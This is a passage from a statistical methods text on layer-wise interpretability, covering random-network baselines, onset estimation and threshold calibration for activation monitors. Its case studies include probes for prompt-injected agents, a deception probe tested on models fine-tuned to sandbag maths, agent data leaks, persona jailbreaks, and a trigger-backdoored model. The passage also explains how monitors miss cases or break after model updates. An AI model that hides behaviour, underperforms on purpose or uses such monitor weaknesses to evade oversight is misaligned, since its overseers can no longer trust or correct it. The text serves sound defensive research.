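Applying a method to a network with random weights shows what the method can find from the text and architecture without any training. Shuffling the labels cannot show this because it also removes the link between the labels and the words.

To use this baseline for projection scores, a researcher needs to rebuild the concept vector in each random network. A direction from the trained network has no counterpart in a fully random one, so using it to score random activations would be little more informative than a random-direction baseline. *The Dead Salmons* also suggests randomly rotating the activations as a null that takes less compute. Random rotations can be useful for a fixed concept vector, but if the researcher rebuilds the vector after the rotation, every dot product and AUROC stays the same.

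The result also depends on how the researcher randomises the weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random weights of the same mean and variance. In another, they used the model's weights from before training. The first version resembled the trained model more closely. They suggest this is because the size of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer.

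Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on trained and random versions of networks, had a language model explain the resulting features, and scored how well the explanations predicted where the features were active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. But features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in the trained networks, while in the random networks they still responded to only one or a few. A statistic that matches across trained and random networks is therefore insensitive to training, but training may still have changed the features in other ways.

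Using a random network as the baseline can also give some statistics a meaningless scale. For example, gradients describe how small changes to the weights affect a model's output. If they are much larger at random initialisation than in the trained model, the baseline will mostly reflect that difference in size. Nadaf measured gradients in a trained model and used a random direction in the same model as the baseline, so this problem did not arise.

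The same problem can affect any statistic that depends on the scale of the activations, including raw projection scores and gaps between group means. It matters less for AUROC, d′ and probe accuracy, because multiplying every activation by the same number leaves AUROC and d′ unchanged and should have little effect on a well-tuned probe. But random weights can also change how the variance is spread over directions, which affects all three. A researcher can check for both problems by comparing the average activation length and the effective number of dimensions in the random and trained networks.

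A baseline needs more than one or two random networks because they differ from one another. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compared models by how well their activations matched human brain recordings, averaging the scores over depth to avoid a search for the best layer. On one benchmark, models trained on stories scored 0.057 higher than random networks and 0.053 higher than models trained on code. After a Holm correction, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni, the p-values were 0.145 and 0.0000002, respectively. The gaps were almost the same size, but the first was much less certain because the random networks varied more, and the degrees of freedom suggest that there were only a few.

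A very small spread in the null values causes the opposite problem. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) points out that a z-score means little if the null values differ by less than the measurement precision. For example, if the recorded accuracies of the random networks differ only by rounding, a trivial improvement can give a z-score of 25.

### The first layer where a concept appears

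The first layer with a significant result depends on the number of texts as well as on the model, although researchers often take it as the onset of a concept. Suppose the true separation grows steadily with depth, from a d′ of 0.05 at layer 1 to 1.6 at layer 32. With n texts per group, the standard error of d′ is about √(2/n). For 32 independent layers, the maximum-statistic threshold is about 2.95 standard errors.

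| Texts per group | d′ needed to pass | First layer where the true d′ is this high |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.93 | 19 |
| 50 | 0.59 | 12 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 6 |
| 800 | 0.15 | 3 |

The concept is present from layer 1 in every row. A researcher with 20 texts per group might report that it emerges in the second half of the network, while one with 800 might report that it is present almost from the start.

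*Using cluster-based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets* (Rousselet, 2024) measured this bias in simulated recordings of electrical brain activity, where the onset is a point in time. Each of 10,000 simulations compared 50 trials of noise with 50 trials of noise plus a signal starting at 160 milliseconds. The table shows four of the six methods tested.

| Method | Typical delay | Onsets reported too early |
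|---|---|---|
| Maximum statistic | 44 ms | 1.5% |
| Cluster sum, which tests runs of neighbouring high values together | 34 ms | 0.3% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 22 ms | 32.3% |
| Change point, which looks for a shift in the curve's mean and variance | 24 ms | 5.6% |

All the methods typically found the onset late, because the signal started small. Benjamini-Hochberg had the shortest typical delay, but about a third of its onsets were too early. Larger samples reduced the delay, but the cluster method was still 18 milliseconds late with 150 trials per condition. Taking the median onset over 20 simulated participants made the estimates far less variable but left the delay almost unchanged. Similarly, averaging onset layers over many concepts will not correct a bias that they all share.

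Even with corrected p-values, separate tests at each layer only show where the evidence passes a threshold. They do not establish an onset, which means that the effect is absent up to one layer and present from the next. If layer 11 has a p-value of 0.06 and layer 12 has one of 0.04, the separation may be the same at both layers. Rousselet notes that onset claims usually rest on treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, without testing the difference between the two points.

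One remedy is to define the onset by effect size, such as the first of three consecutive layers with a d′ of at least 0.5. In the example above, this onset is layer 10 at any sample size, although small samples estimate it poorly. The 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, so the researcher should choose it in advance and show how the onset changes with other thresholds.

### Uncertainty about the onset and the peak

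A bootstrap estimates how much the onset and peak layers would vary with a different sample of texts.

1. Draw texts with replacement from the building set, keeping the number in each group the same. Do the same separately for the held-out set.
2. Use the same drawn texts at every layer to rebuild the concept vectors and recompute the layer profile.
3. Record the peak layer and the onset layer, or note that the profile never reaches the onset threshold.
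4. Repeat about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded layers gives an approximate interval for each.

If the two sets are not drawn from separately, copies of the same text could appear in both and inflate the separation. If the texts are paired or grouped by topic, the researcher should draw whole pairs or topics. For data from 50 simulated participants, Rousselet first drew participants and then trials within each participant, so that the interval included both sources of variation. A study of several models could draw models first and then texts. The interval describes only sampling variation, so it does not correct a late bias in the onset estimate.

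The peak layer is often very uncertain because many profiles have a broad plateau. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.90 at layer 14 and 0.91 at layer 20, and their difference has a standard error of 0.02. Layer 14 will then score higher in about 31% of samples. If the bootstrap peaks form two separate clusters, a histogram is more informative than an interval. If several layers reach an AUROC of 1.0, the reported peak depends on the rule for breaking ties, and the researcher should report all the tied layers.

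To claim that one concept peaks later than another, a researcher should bootstrap the difference between the two peak layers, using the same resampled texts for both concepts where possible. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* uses this method on magnetic recordings of brain activity and reports intervals for both the peak times and the differences between them.

### Comparing models with different numbers of layers

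A deeper model has more layers to test, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 76% for 28 independent layers and 98% for 80. With 50 texts per group and no real effect, the highest AUROC averages about 0.62 across the 28 layers and 0.64 across the 80. A larger model could therefore appear to represent a concept slightly better only because it has more layers.

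A separate maximum-statistic test for each model gives valid p-values but does not make peak heights comparable across models. Comparing peak heights also requires the same number of candidate layers in each model, for example 20 spaced evenly from the start of the network to the end. *Signatures of semantic search* divides each model's layers into five roughly equal groups by depth. Each group contains 16 layers in an 80-layer model but only five or six in a 28-layer model, so averaging within groups may remove more noise from the deeper model.

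Testing the same number of layers in two models does not guarantee equally strong searches, because the chosen layers may be more closely correlated in one model than in the other. Choosing each model's layer on one set of texts and comparing the models on another avoids this problem. Onset and peak positions also need a common scale, such as the percentage of the network's depth. One layer is 3.6% of a 28-layer model and 1.25% of an 80-layer model, so a difference of two or three percentage points is too small to measure in the 28-layer model.

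## Choosing the score above which a concept counts as present

A concept vector can pass every test described so far and still be unreliable for deciding whether a single input contains the concept. That decision requires a threshold, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that a usable one exists, because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including those that would flag half of all concept-free texts.

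Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured how far a classifier's ranking accuracy can diverge from its detection rate at a fixed threshold. In one test, an AI agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read tool results that contained planted instructions, and a classifier trained on its activations predicted whether the agent would carry them out. The agent made ten attempts at each task. With activations averaged over the whole request, the classifier ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. The threshold was meant to let safe attempts trigger a flag in no more than 5% of tasks. At that threshold, the classifier flagged none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC compared single attempts, while the threshold had to exceed the highest-scoring safe attempt in nearly every task.

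The vector with the best AUROC may not be the best one to use with a strict threshold. When Gao retrained a refusal detector to do well at low false positive rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at a 10% limit on false positives rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false positives. This is weak evidence, because Gao had already seen the test results, and the same approach reduced detection at a 5% limit.

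### Calibrating on concept-free inputs

The following procedure sets a threshold for a chosen false positive rate, α.

1. Fix the concept vector, layer and token rule.
2. Collect n concept-free inputs that resemble the inputs to be judged in length, format, language and topic. Leave out any that helped to build the vector or choose the layer.
3. Compute one score for each unit that can raise an alarm, such as a message or a whole conversation.
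4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the k-th as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Flag only inputs that score strictly higher.
5. Score a separate set of inputs that contain the concept. The share above the threshold is the detection rate.
6. Score fresh concept-free inputs to check the false positive rate.

With 1,000 controls and α = 5%, k is 951. A new concept-free input is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible ranks among the controls, and 50 of those ranks lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5.0%. With fewer than 19 controls, k is larger than n, so the procedure gives no threshold at the 5% level.

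Step 3 matters when scores vary within a unit. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a system for detecting coordinated probing of computer networks, applies the same rule to 299 harmless streams of web requests. It takes the highest score in each stream and uses the 297th-lowest of these scores as the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. That rate applies to one decision per complete stream, and only if future streams are about as long.

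### What each kind of threshold assumes

The table applies common threshold rules to the earlier example, in which scores average 10 for texts without the concept and 18 for texts with it. Both groups have bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 4.

| Rule | Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| Midpoint between the group averages | 14 | 16% | 84% |
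| Best F1, concept in half of the texts | 13.4 | 20% | 88% |
| Best F1, concept in 1% of the texts | 19.9 | 0.7% | 32% |
| Lowest weighted error, false positives weighted ten times as heavily as misses | 18.6 | 1.6% | 44% |
| Fixed false positive rate of 5% | 16.6 | 5% | 64% |
| Fixed false positive rate of 1% | 19.3 | 1% | 37% |
| z-score of 3 | 22 | 0.13% | 16% |

The AUROC is 0.92 in every row. A threshold of zero is arbitrary because projection scores have no natural zero. Even after centring the scores on concept-free texts, about half of those texts score above zero. Using the midpoint assumes that the groups have similar spreads and that false positives and false negatives matter equally.

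F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that contain the concept, with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection / (precision + detection)

Precision depends on how common the concept is, so the best threshold does too. In the table, the best threshold rises from 13.4 to 19.9 when the share of texts with the concept falls from 50% to 1%. A threshold tuned on a balanced dataset will produce too many false alarms where the concept is rare.

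Another option is to weight the errors explicitly. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the false positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. This method needs labelled attacks as well as controls, and poorly chosen weights will produce a poor threshold.

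Choosing the threshold to give a fixed false positive rate doesn't require examples of the concept or normally distributed scores. It does assume that the controls are representative of future concept-free inputs. The researcher has to measure detection separately, because fixing the false positive rate doesn't guarantee that the threshold will detect the concept often enough to be useful.

A z-score threshold also assumes that the scores are normally distributed. If they have an exponential upper tail instead, about 1.8% of concept-free texts exceed a z-score of 3, nearly 14 times the share in the table.

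A conformal p-value applies the formula from the shuffled-label test to a single input, but counts the controls that score at least as high as that input instead of counting shuffles. Flagging inputs with p ≤ α gives the same decisions as the calibration procedure, but the p-value also measures how unusual each flagged input is. Both methods assume that a new concept-free input is exchangeable with the controls. The guarantee applies to each input separately, so a monitor that checks 10,000 concept-free inputs at the 5% level will raise about 500 false alarms.

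### How many controls a claim needs

Suppose a researcher fixes a threshold and sees no false alarms in 100 controls. If the true false positive rate is f, the probability of this result is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

The true false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. For larger samples of n controls without a false alarm, this upper limit is approximately 3/n. It takes 59 controls without a false alarm to show that the rate is at most 5%, and 299 to show that it is at most 1%.

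These controls must be independent, so repeated attempts at one task count once. In a test on a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent controls. Even a 10% limit requires 29, so Gao set no threshold for that test, although the AUROC was 0.87.

The calibration procedure achieves the chosen rate on average across sets of controls, but the threshold from any one set can be too high or too low. For a 5% target, the actual rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points with 100 controls and 0.7 with 1,000. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) measured this variation for a detector of hidden marks in AI output. Over 20 random splits into 200 calibration items and 800 test items, a 5% target produced actual rates between 2.4% and 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Random splitting alone would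 give a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so explaining the spread doesn't require any difference between the calibration and test data.

A researcher who wants 95% confidence that the actual false-positive rate is below 5% needs a stricter threshold. With 100 controls, Gao uses the second-highest control score, whereas the basic procedure would use the fifth-highest. A stricter threshold detects fewer true cases. In a test on high-stakes inputs with only 69 controls, the strictest available threshold flagged 0.7% of new controls and 64% of the true cases. The detector's AUROC was 0.957, and some of the missed cases would probably have passed a threshold that allowed the full 5%.

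### A deception probe calibrated on the wrong unit

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) set the threshold of their deception probe to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the original study claimed that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at this threshold. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. When they corrected the error, detection fell to 73.2%.

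The probe is a linear classifier trained on true and false statements that follow instructions to be honest or deceptive. Its score for a response is the average over the response's tokens. The threshold should therefore be the 99th percentile of these averages over ordinary responses from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The released code instead took the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across all the responses.

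The pooled threshold was too lenient here, even though averages usually vary less than single tokens, which would make it too strict. Differences in response length could explain this. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 responses have 200 tokens each, while the other 20 have 10 tokens each and score high throughout. The short responses supply only 0.1% of the tokens, so they hardly affect the pooled percentile. But they make up 2% of the responses, so the 99th percentile of the response averages falls among them.

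Cooney and colleagues also applied a corrected version of the probe to 13 models that they had fine-tuned to hide a behavior, such as deliberately failing maths questions. The median AUROC was 0.75, but the median balanced accuracy was 0.52. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest responses that the probe correctly passes. If deceptive and honest responses both had bell-shaped score distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The threshold set on ordinary chat therefore probably separated the two groups less well than the scores allowed. A better threshold would not have fully restored the probe's performance, because AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, had also fallen from the 0.91 measured when the same base models were prompted to lie.

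### Averaging over tokens or taking the highest

The choice between a mean and a maximum changes the null distribution as well as the signal. If concept-free token scores are independent, with standard deviation σ, the mean over T tokens has a standard deviation of σ/√T. Long texts therefore have averages close to the overall mean. The maximum instead rises with length. If a single token exceeds the threshold with probability q, the chance that at least one of T tokens does is

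1 − (1 − q)ᵀ

The table assumes bell-shaped token scores and a concept that raises the scores of 20 tokens by 3σ each. The second column uses a threshold calibrated on 50-token texts. The last two columns use a separate threshold for each text length, set to flag 1% of concept-free texts.

| Tokens in the text | False positive rate of the maximum with the 50-token threshold | Detection with the mean | Detection with the maximum |
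|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 500 | 10% | 64% | 94% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 7% | 67% |

Taking the mean of the token scores dilutes a short passage in a long text, while taking the maximum requires a higher threshold as the text grows. Real token scores are correlated, so the numbers will differ, but Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes in the table below and chose their thresholds without long inputs, then tested the probes on long inputs. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

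| Score | Short ordinary inputs flagged | Long ordinary inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a linear probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Highest moving average of a linear probe | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Highest weighted average over 10-token windows, nonlinear probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The first two probes look almost identical on short inputs. On long inputs, the mean misses nearly every attack, and the highest moving average flags 13 times as many ordinary inputs. The windowed probe did much better without long training data. Setting separate thresholds for inputs of different lengths is another remedy, and it works with any token rule.

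The SuperActivator study by Goldberg and colleagues gives the strongest case for using the maximum token score. They counted a concept as present if at least one token scored above a threshold, and chose each concept's threshold by F1 on validation data. On COCO photographs, this method reached an F1 of 0.83 with a Llama vision model, compared with 0.67 for the mean over tokens and 0.36 for the last token. The best alternative, asking the model directly, reached 0.69, and this gain of 0.14 was the largest in their main comparison. On short texts labelled with emotions, F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.45.

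Detection was usually best when the threshold was set so that only the top 5–10% of in-concept tokens, those labelled as part of the concept, scored above it. Lower thresholds captured more in-concept tokens but also admitted too many tokens from samples without the concept. A fixed 10% rule beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets, so the result does not depend on tuning the threshold for each concept. Concept vectors from sparse autoencoders were the exception, as the percentage chosen made little difference to them.

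A threshold set at a percentile of the scores of tokens with the concept does not fix the false positive rate. Suppose 10% of tokens with the concept score above the threshold, and so do 0.1% of tokens without it. If tokens are independent, a 500-token text without the concept has a 39% chance of containing at least one token above the threshold.

Goldberg and colleagues attribute the high tail to attention heads that both respond to a concept and write it back into the residual stream. In an idealised head of this kind, the gap between two tokens' scores grows from one layer to the next by the factor

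1 + λγV

Here γ is how strongly the head responds to the concept, λ is how strongly it writes the concept back, and V is the attention-weighted variance of the token scores. When the weighted scores have a long upper tail, gaps between high-scoring tokens grow fastest. The derivation applies whenever tokens have different scores, even if they differ only by chance in concept-free text. In their data, the concept-free scores stayed roughly bell-shaped around zero at every layer. But the maximum depends on the most extreme scores, which can change a lot while the overall shape looks the same. A threshold based on the maximum at one layer may therefore fail at the next, even after correcting for activation length.

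### Long conversations and repeated alarms

A monitor that scores every message or tool call has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over 5 checks, 40% over 10 and 64% over 20. Gao points out that collecting more individual checks does not solve this problem, because the false alarm rate per conversation also depends on how the checks are correlated.

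*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) compared the two kinds of threshold for a probe that detects when an AI agent leaks information. A threshold that flagged about 5% of control calls caught most leaking calls in the development data, but also raised at least one alarm in a sizeable share of the episodes in which the agent refused to leak. A threshold that flagged about 5% of whole control episodes caught only about a third of leaking episodes before the first leak. If each interrupted episode causes problems for the operator, the lower detection rate is the relevant one.

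A monitor that raises an alarm if the score at any of several layers exceeds the threshold needs a similar correction. The researcher can calibrate the highest standardised score across the layers, as in the maximum-statistic test.

### Base rates and the share of alarms that are right

A false positive rate of 1% does not mean that 99% of alarms are right. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 messages, of which one in 1,000 contains the concept, and detects 80% of true cases. It flags 80 of the 100 messages with the concept and 999 of the 99,900 without it. The share of correct alarms is

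80 / (80 + 999) = 7.4%

In general, with π for the share of inputs that contain the concept, D for the detection rate and F for the false positive rate:

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

If the researcher had based the 1% false positive rate on 100 controls without a false alarm, the true rate could be almost 3%, in which case only about 2.6% of alarms would be right. For half of the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to be 0.08%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 3,700 controls without a false alarm.

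A second check can make low precision acceptable. If a probe raises 80 true and about 1,000 false alarms, and a reviewer confirms 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, 64 true and about 50 false alarms remain, so about 56% are right. Kramár and colleagues automated a similar step with two thresholds. They accepted the probe's result for inputs that scored below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sent the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

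### A percentile that triggers a correction

A threshold can also decide when to change the model's activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built a vector v by subtracting the average activation across many role-played characters from the average when the model answers as its usual Assistant. They then prevented the projection from falling below a cap, τ:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

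If v has length 1, τ is 10 and an activation scores 7, the formula adds 3v and raises the score to 10. An activation that already scores 10 or more does not change.

In one study, researchers computed percentiles of projection scores from 912,000 samples of the model acting as the Assistant or as another character. They tested the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as thresholds for capping, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful responses and preserving the model's abilities. For Qwen3-32B, they applied the caps at layers 46 to 53 of 64. With the best settings, harmful responses to prompts that use a persona to get around safety training fell by nearly 60%, without a loss on four ability tests. They chose the settings using these same measurements, so the reduction may be smaller on new prompts.

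The samples behind this 25th percentile include role-play as well as ordinary responses, so it does not correspond to a 25% false positive rate. Adding more low-scoring role-play would lower the score at that percentile even if the Assistant's ordinary responses scored the same. Lu and colleagues also report that the average Assistant response lies near the 25th percentile. If ordinary responses are spread evenly around that average, about half of them fall below the cap. The cap would then be useless as an alarm, but it can be nearly harmless as a correction, because it barely changes a response that scores just below it.

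### When the inputs or the model change

A threshold is valid only for the model, layer and kind of input that produced the control scores, because the level and spread of scores on inputs without the concept can change with each of them. A different model also needs a new vector, because it has its own activation space. Cooney and colleagues trained a separate probe for every model, including each fine-tuned copy.

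Even with the model and layer fixed, new inputs can change the false positive rate. In the planted-instruction test, Gao set a threshold for last-token activations that should have flagged safe attempts on at most 10% of tasks. It flagged them on 14 of the 75 test tasks (18.7%). If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate at least this high would have been about 0.002. The increase probably came from a difference between the two sets of tasks.

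An acceptable overall rate can also hide a high rate in one group. In the same test, a comparison detector that used only text flagged 2 of the 75 tasks at its 5% threshold, and both were among the 14 tasks set in the Slack messaging application. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate for Slack, but its users may see a higher rate than the overall 2.7%.

Language can shift scores too. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that caps calibrated in English for Qwen3-32B do not transfer to other languages. It compares the average activation of the default Assistant in each language with the English cap at layers 46 to 53. If that average lies below the cap, capping would keep changing the model's activations during ordinary conversations in that language.

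Updates to the model have a similar effect. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested monitors trained on a model's original version after routine changes. Most still worked after quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, but fine-tuning a small set of parameters often made them unreliable. The signal was usually still present in the activations, but its direction had shifted away from the monitor's. A new threshold cannot fully correct for this, because the old vector captures less of the signal. Realigning the activations without new labels sometimes repaired the monitors, and the paper recommends retesting them whenever the weights change.

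An operator can detect only some of these failures by tracking the share of inputs that a monitor flags. In the base-rate example, the monitor should flag about 1.08% of messages. If it flags 5%, either the scores for concept-free messages have shifted or the concept has become more common, and reviewing a sample of alarms can show which. But if detection falls from 80% to zero while the scores for concept-free messages stay the same, the share flagged falls only from 1.08% to 1.00%. To notice that failure, the operator has to keep a set of inputs known to contain the concept and rescore them after each update.

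## Layer-by-layer claims that weaken once a baseline is added

Published claims about where a network handles a skill or concept usually rest on one feature of a layer profile, such as its peak, the order of several peaks, or a high value at the last layer. Adding a suitable baseline often removes that feature or changes its meaning, though part of the original claim may still hold.

### ELMo's two layers

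Several early studies found that probes identify parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first recurrent layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents them better. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) repeated the comparison and added a control that assigned each word a random tag. They also tested an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's trained word embeddings. The table shows the results for linear probes.

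| Representation | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The first layer leads by 0.6 points in accuracy, but the second leads by 5.4 points in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's activations show more clearly which word is at each position because this layer is closer to the word embeddings. A probe can then use the word itself as a clue to its tag. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer also barely beats the untrained network, with a lead of 0.3 points, but its selectivity is 10.8 points higher.

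The second layer's lead in selectivity comes entirely from a 6.0-point drop in accuracy on random tags. That drop could happen if the layer discarded information about individual words, so the lead does not prove that the layer represents parts of speech better. Given these figures, a 0.6-point difference in accuracy cannot settle the question either, and Hewitt and Liang leave it open.

The first layer's advantage holds up better for a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. With the simpler of two probes, the first layer had an accuracy of 89.7% and a selectivity of 6.7, compared with 84.5% and 6.2 for the second layer. Hewitt and Liang say that the second layer is consistently more selective across all probes, but this result is a small exception. With the more flexible probe, the second layer's selectivity was higher (1.4, compared with −1.0 for the first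 layer), although neither value is far from zero.

### BERT and the classical language pipeline

Older language software often worked in stages, labelling parts of speech first and resolving meaning later. Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) that BERT's layers follow a similar order. In the 24-layer version, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

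They measured depth in two ways. In the first, a probe received a weighted sum of all the layers, and training chose the weights s₀ to s₂₄, which add up to 1. The average layer was

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ × s_ℓ

In the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ_ℓ is the gain in score from adding layer ℓ, the average layer was

expected layer = Σ ℓ × Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

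The second sum starts at layer 1, so it leaves out whatever a probe can read from the embeddings at layer 0. In the sentences analysed individually, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0. The expected layer for parts of speech therefore describes only the tags that the probe gets wrong at layer 0.

Neither the centre of gravity nor the expected layer shows whether a task has a particular location at all. If the weights were equal at layers 0 to 24, the centre of gravity would be 12, the same as if all the weight were at layer 12. Equal gains at layers 1 to 24 would give an expected layer of 12.5. Tenney and colleagues checked for this by measuring how concentrated the weights and gains were. For two semantic tasks, the weights were close to uniform, so a centre of gravity near the middle would not show that those tasks are located there.

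The two measures also place tasks in different layers. For many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that a probe can predict from shallow statistics. The measures agree much more on the order of the tasks than on the layers involved.

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined this work and an earlier study that reported a similar separation, and concluded that the separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". Using their probe, GridLoc, which also accounts for token positions, training rounds and random seeds, they found stronger regularities than those based on layer depth. They still regard BERT's structure as linguistically founded.

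The order of two tasks' expected layers can change between training runs with different random seeds. If one task has an expected layer of 11.7 and another 12.0, and each value varies by 0.5 between runs, the order could easily reverse in another run. A claim about the order of several tasks needs an uncertainty estimate for each neighbouring pair.

A weaker version of the pipeline claim has some independent support. Tenney and colleagues found the same general order in the 12-layer BERT, and *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports pipeline-like behavior in one monolingual and one multilingual model, with the information for each task spread across layers. The result can also hold when a control task is added. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) compared BERT's layers over 50 runs in a case study using linear probes and Hewitt and Liang's control task, and again found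 part-of-speech information more prevalent in the earlier layers.

The evidence suggests that simpler grammatical information becomes readable in earlier layers on average, but not that processing follows a fixed sequence of stages. Tenney and colleagues found sentences that did not follow the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place, then as an organisation after identifying its semantic role.

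### A French direction that changes from prompt to prompt

A concept vector can be a poor summary of the examples that produced it. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a model trained to switch from English to French after a three-word Latin trigger. They concluded that the trigger's signal crosses the middle layers in a subspace orthogonal to the direction that normally separates French from English.

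They built that direction at each of the 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31) by averaging the French-minus-English difference over 30 pairs of translated sentences and scaling the result to length 1. The projection of the activations onto it dips slightly, then looks high at the last layer. On its own, this curve suggests that French content appears just before the model produces its output.

To check whether the direction was consistent across prompts, they calculated the average cosine between the 30 individual differences. This average peaks at layer 1, declines through the middle layers, partly recovers at layers 22 to 25 and drops again at layer 31. They regard the direction as meaningful only at layers 0 to 5, so the high projection at layer 31 is weak evidence of French content. They also caution that late activations tend to share a direction, which inflates similarities there.

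Scaling the average to length 1 hides this inconsistency. If n differences have equal lengths and an average pairwise cosine of c, each one has a typical cosine with their average of

√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

With 30 unrelated differences, c is 0 and this value is 0.18. The researcher still gets a unit vector, and every pair used to build it points slightly towards it, but a new pair has an expected cosine of zero with it.

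The average can still be useful when consistency is low. If c is 0.05 because every difference contains the same weak French component plus independent noise, the average of 30 differences has a cosine of about 0.78 with that component. In the trigger study, linear probes recognised natural French text at every layer, so the activations carried information about language even at layers where the individual differences disagreed.

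The inconsistency also weakens the claim about orthogonality. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge that layers 16 to 29 have "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to", but their abstract and conclusion still call the signal orthogonal. Their probes classified triggered prompts as English through much of the middle and late network, but this doesn't test orthogonality, because the trigger could raise a probe's score without changing the classification. If the score rose from −8 to −5, the probability of French would rise only from 0.03% to 0.7%, and both values would look like zero on a plot. A better test would compare the raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities, for the real trigger and a scrambled version of it at the same layer.

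Their main defence is a set of experiments that do not use the French direction. When they replaced the activation at the final token position with one from a corrupted prompt, the French output disappeared, whichever layer they chose. This is good evidence that the signal passes through that position, but it does not show which direction carries it.

In the reverse experiment, Kulumba and colleagues restored the original activation in a corrupted prompt. Restoring it at layer 3 recovered 1% of the trigger's effect when the corruption was random noise, but 47% when common English words replaced the trigger. They explain that the noise prevented later attention heads from assembling the rest of the trigger. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the results for the two baselines differed by no more than about 3 percentage points. The noise baseline therefore makes the signal seem to reach the final position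 later than the word baseline does.

### A random-direction baseline with the wrong p-value

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) studied how three chat models represent moral questions that appeal to rules and those that appeal to outcomes. Shi built one direction for this difference in framing and another for whether the action was acceptable. To test whether the two directions work independently, Shi added them to the activations at layers 5 and 10 in both orders and measured how much the order changed the model's answers.

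The average change over 30 questions was 0.719. For 100 pairs of random directions, the changes had a mean of 0.915 and a standard deviation of 0.134. Shi reports t = −4.20 and p < 0.0001, but the evidence is much weaker than those values suggest. The observed average is about 1.5 standard deviations below the random mean, and Shi places it at the 8th percentile of the random pairs.

| Calculation | Result |
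|---|---|
| Distance from the random mean, (0.719 − 0.915) / 0.134 | −1.46 standard deviations |
| One-sided p-value, if the random values follow a bell curve | 0.07 |
| One-sided p-value from the rank, (8 + 1) / (100 + 1) | 0.089 |
| Smallest p-value that 100 random pairs can give by rank | 0.0099 |

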